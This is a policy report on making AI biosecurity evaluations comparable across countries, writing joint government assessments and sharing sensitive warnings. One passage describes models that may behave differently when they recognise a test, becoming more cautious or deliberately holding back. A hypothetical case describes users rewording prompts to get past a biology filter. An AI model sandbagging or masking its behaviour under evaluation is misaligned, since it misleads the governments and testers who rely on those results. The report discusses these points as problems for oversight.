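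Published reports give the least detail where it is most needed for comparing results. Reed and colleagues, some of whom also wrote STREAM, examined three company reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. None included an example question or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the main findings but generally keeping in-depth methods and detailed analysis within trusted networks. In the 2024 maths exercise, the institutes found out why their scores differed by sharing code and output logs. Under the working group's rule, participants could have seen that the scores differed and listed possible reasons, but could not have exchanged unpublished logs to find the right one.

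The drawbacks of this rule seem acceptable for a group that writes guidance on methods, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which of two conflicting results is correct. As a partial workaround, Chinese and Western testers could run the same harmless questions on an openly available model and publish all their code and logs, which the group could then discuss freely. For sensitive tests, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement, but another country would still have to trust the body.

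### The government institutes' network

Government testers work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the NTI group includes evaluators from outside the network.

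*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes what members agreed after meeting in San Diego in 2025. They thought every evaluation should have a stated objective, be repeatable in principle and report its uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, and left open how much information evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since answered the question about sharing in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED). The institute wants evaluators to be open by default but to withhold hazardous test questions and methods of defeating safeguards, and to give trusted governments more detail than the public.

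In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its most useful distinction is between scoring answers, which evaluators should always do in the same way, and obtaining them, which can vary with the purpose. Instructions that suit one model may suit another badly, so using the same instructions for both could understate what the second can do. The guidance leaves out safeguard tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it covers only part of one of the three kinds of study. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will next pay particular attention to agents.

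The network's joint exercises have not dealt with biological risk. After the 2024 pilot, the network ran an exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes. It also ran one on agents, covering data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The closest precedent is from December 2024, when two members, UK AISI and its American counterpart, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release, including on biology. Their 2026 joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about cyber capabilities.

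Two institutes cannot reproduce each other's results if only one has access to the model, and access is an obstacle even among allies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The British institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

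Countries may end up with comparable tests because they use the same supplier. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will provide biological evaluations to the European Commission over three years, and SecureBio's virology test has appeared in some form in reports by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Scores from the same test are easier to compare, but any flaw in the test affects all of them.

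### One model, two scores

In a hypothetical case, institutes in two countries test the same model on 200 questions about failed biology experiments. Institute A announces a score of 45% and Institute B a score of 70%. Both governments want stronger controls on any model that scores above 50%, so one sees no need to act and the other does. The reporting fields might look like this:

| Field | Institute A | Institute B |
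|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out what ordinary users would get | Find out the most the model can do |
| Model version | Same | Same |
| Instructions and tools | Standard instructions, no tools | Standard instructions, no tools |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Maximum |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Evaluator access | Public service | Special access from the developer |
| Answer format | Pick every right answer | Pick the one right answer |
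| Attempts per question | One | One |
| Refusals | 40, scored as wrong | None |
| Score and 95% interval | 45% (38–52%) | 70% (64–76%) |
| Expert baseline | 30%, same format | 30%, taken from the harder format |
| Intended decision | Whether the public service needs better filters | How much protection the model itself needs |

Chance does not explain the gap, since the 25-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 34 points.

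Refusals explain part of the gap. Institute A's model got 90 of 200 questions right and refused 40. Its score is 45% if the institute counts refusals as wrong, 56% if it leaves them out (90 of 160), and 65% if it counts them as right, as OpenAI does in one of its adjusted scores. Even counting refusals as right leaves five points unexplained, so something else must also differ.

The field for attempts matters because a difference in the number allowed could have explained the whole gap between the two institutes' results. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt will score about 70% if testers count a question as solved when either of two independent attempts is right (1 − 0.55²). Here both institutes allowed one attempt, which rules out that explanation.

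To find out how much each difference contributes to the gap, the institutes have to rerun the test, changing one thing at a time. Suppose Institute A gets access to the version without safeguards, and the model's score rises to 54%. The model now answers 18 of the 40 questions it had refused correctly, a lower rate than on the others, so leaving the refusals out had overstated its accuracy. Maximum reasoning effort raises the score to 60%, and the one-answer format raises it to 70%. Differences in the system account for 15 of the 25 points, and the difference in procedure accounts for ten. The split depends somewhat on the order of the changes. If the institute had changed the format first, while the model was still refusing a fifth of the questions, the format might have added only eight points.

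Before the new runs, the institutes could conclude only that the model could answer about 70% of these questions in one configuration and format, and that their two reports did not contradict each other. Now they can also say that, without safeguards and at maximum effort, the model answers about 60% in the harder format, twice the experts' score in that format. This is above the 50% mark, so Institute A's original score did not justify taking no action on the model. Institute B should withdraw its comparison of 70% with 30%, because its experts faced a harder test than its model did. Reed and colleagues had to add the same warning when they compared experts' virology scores with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

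Without an uplift study, neither institute can say that the model would help a novice finish laboratory work. The 40 refusals also do not show that the safeguards would stop a determined user, because Institute A asked each question only once and did not try to bypass the safeguards.

### When a full report still misleads

Evaluators can fill in every field and still draw the wrong conclusion. One reason is saturation, which happens when models all score near the highest level a test can measure, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. This may be why o1 and o3 both scored 59%, even though that is well short of 100%. Human baselines have a related problem. In SecureBio's evaluation, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on four written tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions on one of them. Once models outscore the experts, comparing them with experts gives governments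 little help in telling a stronger model from a weaker one.

Leaked questions inflate a model's score. If a test is public, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, and an agent with internet access may look up the answers. Canada's institute proposes keeping a large share of the questions secret and comparing scores on the secret and public questions. If a model scores 80% on 100 public questions and 60% on 100 secret ones of equal difficulty, the 20-point gap has a 95% interval of about 8 to 32 points, which is good evidence of a leak. But secrecy stops other countries from checking whether the questions are good, and a government may be reluctant to rely on a test that only a rival's institute has seen.

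Weak testing can make a model's score too low. The instructions may have confused the model, the software may have missed a polite refusal, or a hosting company may have been running a degraded copy. The network's guidance advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. It also advises them to improve their instructions on one set of questions and report the score on another, because adjusting their methods on the questions they report can push the score too high.

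The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when something in a question suggests it is being tested. If it became more cautious, its safeguards would look stronger than they are, and if it held back, it would look less capable than it is. Either error would wrongly reassure governments. Evaluators can search the records for places where the model mentions being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure that. Two institutes that used the same recognisable questions could get matching scores and both be wrong. Agreement between countries is more convincing when their testers wrote different questions and presented them differently, even though that makes the scores harder to compare.

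## Writing a joint assessment that governments will use

Once test results are comparable, someone still has to interpret them. A joint assessment must turn a trial of novices, some benchmark scores and a few company reports into conclusions that a minister can act on and that officials in rival countries will not dismiss as propaganda.

Three current efforts each have some of what a joint assessment needs. The International AI Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI, with advisers from many governments. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has a wider membership and scope. NTI's horizon scans focus on AI and biology, but governments have no formal role in them. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, whose member governments approve its main summaries line by line.

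### The mandate

The mandate determines who requests the assessment and which risks it may cover. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition and housed its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote it, narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They dropped subjects such as copyright and the environment, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

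The UN General Assembly created its panel by resolution in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and Russia voted in favour. With that much support, the panel can claim to speak to every government, which the British-run report cannot do. Zeng and colleagues, whose Chinese and British co-leads wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, would probably consider that claim decisive.

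Agreement required restricting the subject, so the resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that biological misuse also falls outside the panel's mandate to the extent that it concerns the military. The panel can therefore assess how AI affects the risk from terrorists or careless laboratories, but not from state weapons programmes. An assessment with the same limit would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out Nathan Paxton's concern that rivals misread each other's intentions.

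### Choosing the authors

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a writing team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed. The writers include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Nicole Wheeler of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who is also a member of the AIxBio Global Forum. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, including China, India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, each nominated one adviser, as did the UN, the OECD and the European Union.

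The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed, and Russia is not among the nominating governments. American experts still took part. Several writers work at Stanford, Harvard or MIT, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI supplied reviewers.

A government that nominates an adviser to the assessment agrees to have that person comment on drafts. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its Chair or any supporting government. Journalists therefore overstated governments' support when they wrote that 30 countries "backed" the assessment.

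The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from Russia. The US government opposed the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Their expertise covers technical and applied AI, safety, policy and ethics, but the panel's description of it does not mention biosecurity. A joint assessment of AI and biology would need virologists, people who test AI models, a DNA supplier and someone who has seen beginners fail at laboratory work.

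Few people know the subject well, and many of them work for organisations with a stake in the answer. Assessments also share contributors. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to his report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

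### Rules of evidence

Authors have to decide what they will accept as evidence before they know which side the evidence helps. Accepting only peer-reviewed studies would exclude most of what is known about current models, because it comes from test results that developers publish themselves when they release a model. But if authors accept everything, they let companies supply the facts about their own products. The members of the United Nations panel point out that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

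A workable compromise is to include company evidence and label it. Bengio and colleagues mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, but their section on biology shows the limits of this. They write that AI without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" in a recent uplift study using stand-in tasks. They cite the same document for this study as for Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4, so the developer ran or reported the study itself. A minister who reads the sentence without the reference list will not learn that. When a finding relies mainly on a developer's own account, the sentence should name the developer.

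To avoid common mistakes, authors should also group sources by who produced them and print the date after which they accepted no new evidence.

In their February 2026 section on biology, Bengio and colleagues found that leading models match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and that agents can now operate biological software and laboratory equipment. They cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. They also report that earlier uplift studies found small or no effects, generally not statistically significant, and that it is unclear whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the danger.

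### Drafting and review by governments

Scientists write the long chapters of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report, answer written comments from experts and governments, and then draft a Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the member governments meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. Governments find the summary hard to disown because their own officials accepted each sentence.

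Government approval takes time and tends to remove whatever embarrasses a participant. In 2014, when governments approved the summary of a report on limiting climate change, they cut material that grouped countries' emissions by income, although it stayed in the full report. Approval also doesn't guarantee that governments will support a report later. In December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of another climate report, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at UN talks.

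The more governments review a text, the more of its sentences will draw an objection. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of finding any given sentence unacceptable, and they judge independently. With ten governments, at least one would object to about 18% of the sentences (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 30, the share rises to about 45%. Delegates would rewrite most of those sentences rather than delete them, and readers of the final text could not tell which ones had been weakened.

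The International AI Safety Report gave its writers full discretion over its content. Government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups commented on a consolidated draft, and the writers used the comments "where appropriate". The UN panel also controls its own text, although governments appointed its members.

| Body | What governments do | Who has the final say | Pace | AI and biology |
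|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment | Chair and writers | Yearly, with some updates between | One section, shared with chemical risks |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Appoint the members | The members, by broad consensus | Yearly, with briefs on single topics | One entry in a list of evidence gaps |
| NTI's horizon scans | Nothing formal | NTI and its author | Two editions in the first half of 2026 | The whole subject |
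| IPCC | Nominate authors and approve summaries | Scientists for the chapters, governments and scientists together for the summaries | Main reports every five to seven years | None |

Independent authorship looks like the better choice for AI and biology. The authors could let each government comment in writing, publish the comments with their replies, and print a one-page response from any government that disagrees. A government could still ignore the assessment, but it would have to give a reason or leave its response page blank, and the passages it disliked would stay in the text.

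### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Climate scientists work mostly with public data, so a delegate who doubts a temperature record can ask a national weather service to check it. Much of the evidence on AI and biology is unavailable to delegates. Bengio and colleagues note that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, and that evaluators sometimes withhold results they consider too sensitive. A delegate would then have to decide whether to approve a sentence based on trust in its writers, without seeing the evidence for it.

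Private companies also own many of the models and the records of how people use them, and can withdraw access, a problem that climate scientists studying the atmosphere don't have. A developer that disliked one year's assessment could be less helpful the next, so authors who depend on its cooperation have a reason to soften their criticism. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give the authors a fixed set of results, but only those with jurisdiction over the developers could do so.

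Evidence about AI also ages much faster. A climate assessment remains broadly right for several years because the climate changes slowly relative to the reporting cycle. The biology findings of the International AI Safety Report were out of date almost at once. The report said that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could give substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies needed to confirm this. It also mentioned a study of novices that the Frontier Model Forum had helped to fund and that had not yet reported. This was almost certainly the laboratory trial of 153 people, which then found no significant difference in completion of the core tasks between participants with and without AI. The report was right to be cautious, but anyone reading the yearly edition today still gets the earlier picture.

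### Stating confidence

The IPCC uses two scales that people often confuse. One expresses the probability of an outcome in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The other rates confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence exists and how well it agrees. Two experts might both put the chance of some event at 30%, but with different confidence. The expert with high confidence expects the next study to change that figure little, while the one with low confidence would not be surprised if it moved to 10% or 60%.

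Most judgements about AI and biology would carry low confidence, so governments may question whether they were worth paying for. The label is still useful because ministers who see it know to choose measures that are easy to reverse or worth having even if the judgement is wrong. The main drawback of giving probabilities as numbers is false precision, because newspapers will report "70%" without saying that it is a guess by fifteen people.

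Bengio and colleagues used forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for some of their scenarios, but their section on biology has no probabilities or confidence levels. They refer to "substantial uncertainty", which one reader may take to mean that the danger is probably small and another that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe.

Organisers can ask each author privately for a probability before the first discussion, and ask again afterwards. Forecasters' estimates tend to converge once they see one another's answers, so the first round shows how much the authors already agreed. If the estimates ranged from 5% to 80% before the discussion and from 30% to 40% after it, the report should give both ranges.

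### Recording dissent

When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their positions and cites their supporters. According to the report, some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for novices, while others think that AI already makes weapons development somewhat easier than internet access alone does. The report also describes an open debate over whether AI mainly helps skilled attackers or beginners.

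This is fair to both camps, but a reader cannot tell how many of the report's own experts belong to each or what result would change their minds. The chapter on loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) is more helpful because it traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will use them.

The UN panel's members describe their report as a "broad consensus" and say that no member is expected to endorse every point. They don't identify which points are disputed, so a member under pressure at home can disown any sentence, and a government that dislikes a finding can hope that most members privately disagreed with it.

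A recorded minority view should state how many authors hold it, why they hold it, and what evidence would change their minds. Naming these authors lets readers check for conflicts of interest, but could expose them to retaliation from their employers or governments. Authors from countries that punish disagreement may need anonymity. Dissents also need a limit, or two determined authors could object to every page. A simple rule would be to require each dissent to cite evidence and have the support of two authors from different countries.

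### A yearly report or short updates

A yearly schedule gives authors time to weigh one kind of evidence against another and reviewers time to find mistakes, but it also means officials rely on older evidence. The UN panel's members cite an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a report stops taking evidence three months before publication and officials use it for a year, its newest evidence is 15 months old by the end. At the estimated rate, the length of those tasks would have grown by a factor of 4 to 13 in that time. With a report every three months and a one-month delay, it would have at most about doubled. AI's biological capabilities may improve at a different rate, but the comparison shows how much the publication schedule can matter.

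Working quickly can also weaken an assessment, as the UN panel's first report shows. The members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They wrote little about biology beyond a short entry in a list of evidence gaps, where they state that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for bioengineered agents and that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. They cite no study there, and the trial of novices would have complicated the first claim.

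The panel can also issue briefs on single topics. Its suggested subjects include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not biology. Other subjects can be added, and the panel's members say they will take on tasks that member states set. A government that wants a UN assessment of AI-enabled biological risk could start by asking for a brief.

NTI's scans are the quickest of the three. For each one, NTI consults roughly 10 to 20 experts from universities, industry and policy, and invites earlier participants back for continuity. An AIxBio Global Forum working group then reviews the draft findings. Returning participants make it easier to notice change, but they can also repeat mistaken views from earlier scans.

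The first scan came out in March 2026 and looked 6 to 18 months ahead. Its first key finding, according to NTI, was that adding language models to biological research tools will broaden what those tools can do. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) reported that capabilities were outpacing governance, but that poor data, the complexity of biology and the models' inability to generalize beyond their training data remained serious constraints.

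NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) followed in May. It reported that protein design tools had improved and that AI coding agents had made computational biology easier to enter. But models trained broadly on biological data still did badly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. They also did worse than purpose-built tools on specific tasks. The more important changes were in policy, including the first serious bipartisan US bill to require DNA synthesis screening.

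In her introduction to the scan, Teran described the progress in biological tools since March as "steady, incremental". But in a post announcing it, she wrote that the convergence of AI and the life sciences "continues to accelerate", and that small advances added up to a significant trajectory. Both descriptions could be true, but an official in a hurry could quote either one. Stated confidence levels and a list of which earlier judgements had changed would have helped.

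Combining regular full assessments with short updates would probably work best. The *International AI Safety Report* has already done this, with a "Key Update" in October 2025 between its first two editions, according to an encyclopaedia entry on the report. For AI and biology, the authors could write a full assessment each year and a two-page note whenever a result arrives that they had said in advance would change a judgement. Most months would then need no note, so officials would have less to read.

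### A paragraph on help for novices

The following paragraph shows what such an assessment might contain. The evidence is real, but the fifteen authors and their opinions are invented.

> Twelve of the fifteen authors think it likely (66–90%) that the leading general-purpose AI models, used without safeguards, less than double a novice's chance of making a known virus within the next twelve months, compared with the internet alone. The novice is assumed to have little laboratory training and to work in a laboratory that someone else has stocked. Confidence is low, because the main laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and only nine of its 153 participants completed the core tasks. The other three authors think current models at least double the chance, because they believe that bad advice caused many of the failures in the trial and that newer models give better advice. The twelve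 would raise their estimate if a trial of about 870 novices with current models found that twice as many finished with AI as without it. The three would lower theirs if the two groups finished at the same rate.

Much of the passage's value lies in its last two sentences, so the authors should check that the proposed trial could settle at least part of the disagreement. If 5% of the 435 people in each group finished, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates would run from about 0.6 to 1.8, which would count against a doubling. If 10% finished with AI and 5% without, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.3. The twelve would have to accept that AI helps, though they could still argue about how much.

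Now suppose that 30 governments have to approve the paragraph. One objects to "without safeguards", because it makes the country's companies sound reckless. Another wants the percentages removed, since fifteen people's opinions are not a measurement. A third dislikes having a minority view in a consensus document, and a fourth cannot promise money for a trial and wants no mention of its size. Each request is reasonable taken alone. The delegates might end up with this:

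> AI may lower some barriers to the misuse of biology, although significant uncertainties remain and further research is needed.

All fifteen authors could sign the shorter paragraph, and so could Michael Imperiale, who stresses how hard the laboratory work is, and the SecureBio scientists, who think this barrier is largely a myth. No trial result would contradict it. A health minister could not learn from it whom to worry about, and a science minister could not tell which study to fund. Fewer people would sign the longer paragraph, but the science minister would learn from it that a trial costing roughly $11 million would settle a good part of the argument.

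### Signs that an assessment is failing

Governments can publicise an assessment without using it. For example, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources hosts a page on the International AI Safety Report and names the Australian who advised on it, but this isn't evidence that the report changed a decision. Organisers should ask each participating government once a year for one decision in which officials used the assessment, including any decision not to act. If several have none after two editions, the assessment probably addresses questions that officials aren't asking.

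Another risk is that sponsors claim more for an assessment than its authors did, which gives sceptical governments an easy reason to reject the whole document. On the United Nations page for the preliminary report, the under-secretary-general who coordinates the panel's secretariat calls the report's account of AI's unequal benefits "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel's job, however, is to analyse existing research, and its members took three months over the report.

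Other warning signs are in the text itself. The same sentence appears in three editions while the studies behind it change, or a confidence level rises without an explanation of which new evidence raised it. Experts who disagree in public sign a report that records no dissent. More and more of the references trace back to the companies under assessment. If a large new trial comes out and the authors can't say within a week which of their judgements it affects, they probably wrote those judgements too vaguely for any evidence to support or contradict them.

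## Passing on warnings and sensitive findings

A joint assessment takes months to write and describes the danger in general terms, but a developer who suspects that a particular user is trying to make a pathogen has to reach an official in the right country within a day or so. The official can do little without specific details, but those details may also help an attacker, expose a company's trade secrets or reveal an intelligence source.

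### What the details can give away

Suppose a tester finds wording that gets past a model's biology filter. The developer needs the exact wording to fix the fault, and other developers need it too because it may work on their models. A health ministry needs to know only that the fault exists, which models have it and when a fix will arrive. Giving the ministry the wording would increase the information hazard without helping anyone act.

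Trade secrets are usually easier to protect than intelligence sources, because an official looking for a suspicious user rarely needs to know how the company's filter works. If a government learned of a plot by intercepting messages, the plotters might guess this from the date of the warning alone. Intelligence agencies often pass on only a rewritten version of a report that leaves out the source. The recipient then has to take the claim on trust, and rivals have little trust in each other.

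Showing a warning to more people has diminishing benefits. If each expert has a 20% chance of spotting a mistake in the warning and a 1% chance of leaking it, a group of ten has an 89% chance of spotting the mistake and about a 10% chance of a leak. With 100 experts, somebody will almost certainly spot the mistake, but the chance of a leak rises to 63%. The 20% and 1% are invented, and the results hold only if the experts act independently, but the example shows why a small group can be enough.

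### A tiered scheme

One solution is to write the same warning in three versions: for the public, for vetted experts and for named government offices.

| Tier | Who decides what goes in | What they remove | How recipients confirm receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The government office that issued the warning, after consulting the developer | Names, exact places, prompts, biological detail and faults that nobody has fixed | Partner offices confirm that they have read it and may ask for corrections |
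| Vetted experts | A small panel with a biologist, an AI tester and a security official | Users' identities, intelligence sources and any detail the experts don't need for their task | Each expert signs in by name, accepts the conditions and answers a set question by a deadline |
| Named government offices | The head of the sending office, within the law on personal data | Intelligence sources, trade secrets, prompts, and names unless the recipient has a legal right to them | A duty officer quotes the case number, restates the request and says when a reply will come |

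Government offices should not automatically see everything that experts see. A virologist may need biological detail that would be useless to a police liaison officer, and the officer may need a name that the virologist should never learn.

The developer can propose cuts but should not make the final decision, because a company might describe an embarrassing fault as an information hazard. Every version should list the kinds of material removed, so that a partner doesn't mistake a short message for weak evidence. The restrictions need an expiry date, since a fault may become harmless once developers have fixed it. However, it can stay dangerous in copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

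Having the recipient restate the request is a simple safeguard against misunderstanding. An automatic receipt shows that a message arrived, but not that anyone understood whether the sender wanted an arrest or just a check of laboratory records.

### The screening-software disclosure

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues. The team, whose partners included Twist Bioscience and IBBIS, had found that the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders could miss some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. They worked on computers and did not make the proteins.

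Wittmann and colleagues handled the finding much as computer security researchers handle a software flaw. Those researchers usually tell the people who can fix the flaw and give them time to do so before publishing. Wittmann's team began the project in 2023, told the makers of screening tools about the finding in confidence and worked with them on updates. By the time the paper came out, updated tools could detect about 97% of the designs that the team thought most likely to keep their function.

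The paper explains the problem in general terms. The team sorted the sensitive data and code into levels by hazard, and IBBIS controls access to them. Applicants must give their name, institution and purpose. IBBIS reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also allows material to be released when it is no longer hazardous, and a successor to take over if IBBIS closes.

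This is a good precedent for managed access, but it has drawbacks. Other scientists can't fully check the result without permission, and someone at an institution unknown to IBBIS may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose. The case was also easier to handle than most warnings will be, because the team knew which companies could fix the flaw, those companies wanted to fix it, and nobody had to accuse a person or a country of wrongdoing.

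### Contact points and exchange among companies

The INHR recommendations ask each government for two contact points, one to connect its own security, health and AI bodies and one to deal with foreign governments. A single office could do both jobs, which would remove one point where a message could be delayed. INHR does not say who should staff the offices or how fast they should reply. The recommendations also call for regular exchange of threat information, but tie it to counter-terrorism and international security, so a warning about a careless laboratory would fit poorly.

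No government appears to have publicly named an office in response. Health ministries already have something similar under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, by which each member country names a focal point that the organisation can reach at any hour. The staff know about outbreaks and may not know how to handle a suspicious chatbot account, but they could at least find a colleague who does.

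Companies need their own exchange because a user banned by one can open an account with another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many biological warnings have passed through it or whether any led to action. No Chinese developer belonged to the Forum at the time, so its members would lose track of a user who moved from an American service to a Chinese one.

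Warnings based on companies' records will also miss many users of open models, which nobody can recall after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency line for AI well before they announced one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland in 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and shifted the discussion to export controls. Officials explored reviving the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

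On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports. Within a week both governments had announced a channel, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes as being for "AI-related incidents". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

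Neither announcement mentions biology or rules it out. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists AI-assisted bioweapons among the two countries' shared concerns, but that wording comes from a news agency, not the agreement. Most examples from journalists and analysts involve computers. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentions warnings about rogue AI and about autonomous actions that the other country could mistake for an attack.

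Whether the planned US-China channel covers a biological warning will depend on how the two governments define an incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest several definitions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system disabling a hospital's computers by mistake. A laboratory accident caused by an AI agent could meet that description, but a person still only asking a chatbot for help would not, because no harm has happened yet. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI, which comes closer to covering that case. Unless the two governments add suspected preparations to the definition, the channel will open for biological cases only after people have fallen ill.

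The United States and China don't seem to have settled the practical questions either. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent still described a direct channel as an aim of the talks in Shenzhen that month.

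The main result he reported afterwards was instead that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The written statements released after the talks did not mention even this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened.

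The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, discussed in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), show what the United States and China would have to build for AI. The centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, operate around the clock. They also carry routine notices, such as advance word of missile launches, so their staff get regular practice. If an AI channel carried only emergencies, its staff would get no such practice, and each message would cause more alarm.

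The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The domestic step matters most for biology, because companies hold the records of suspicious conversations and governments can't pass on incidents that companies don't report to them.

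### A warning from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an AI company in Country A notices four linked accounts, two apparently in A and two in Country B. All four ask about altering the same animal virus. When the filter blocks a question from one account, another soon sends a reworded version. The company's reviewers estimate a 10% chance that the users mean harm. They block the hazardous answers, preserve the records and call A's contact point, which alerts its counterpart in B.

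| Recipient | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government offices in A and B | The type of work, dates, apparent countries, the 10% estimate and a request to look for approved projects | Results of each other's checks, and names if the law allows | The outcome, any corrections and a date for deleting personal data |
| Vetted experts, including safety staff at other AI companies | One biologist on call judges whether the questions make scientific sense | A description of the pattern, without names, so that other companies can search their records | A fuller technical account, including what the reviewers got wrong |
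| The public | Nothing | Nothing, unless people need to take precautions | A short account of the type of case, the response and whether anyone came to harm |

On the first day, B's duty officer calls back within an hour and repeats the request to look for a laboratory with permission to do this work, without approaching anyone yet. The company could close the accounts at once, but that might alert the users before anyone knows who they are. Leaving the accounts open but blocking the hazardous answers allows some time to identify them, provided the company trusts the block.

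The first week's checks could greatly change the estimate. Suppose officials learn that a DNA supplier recently refused a suspicious order from one of the users. Suppose also that such a refusal is 20 times as likely for an attacker as for a legitimate scientist. The 10% estimate is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%. If B's office instead finds an approved vaccine project that matches the questions, and such a match is 20 times as likely for a scientist, the probability falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

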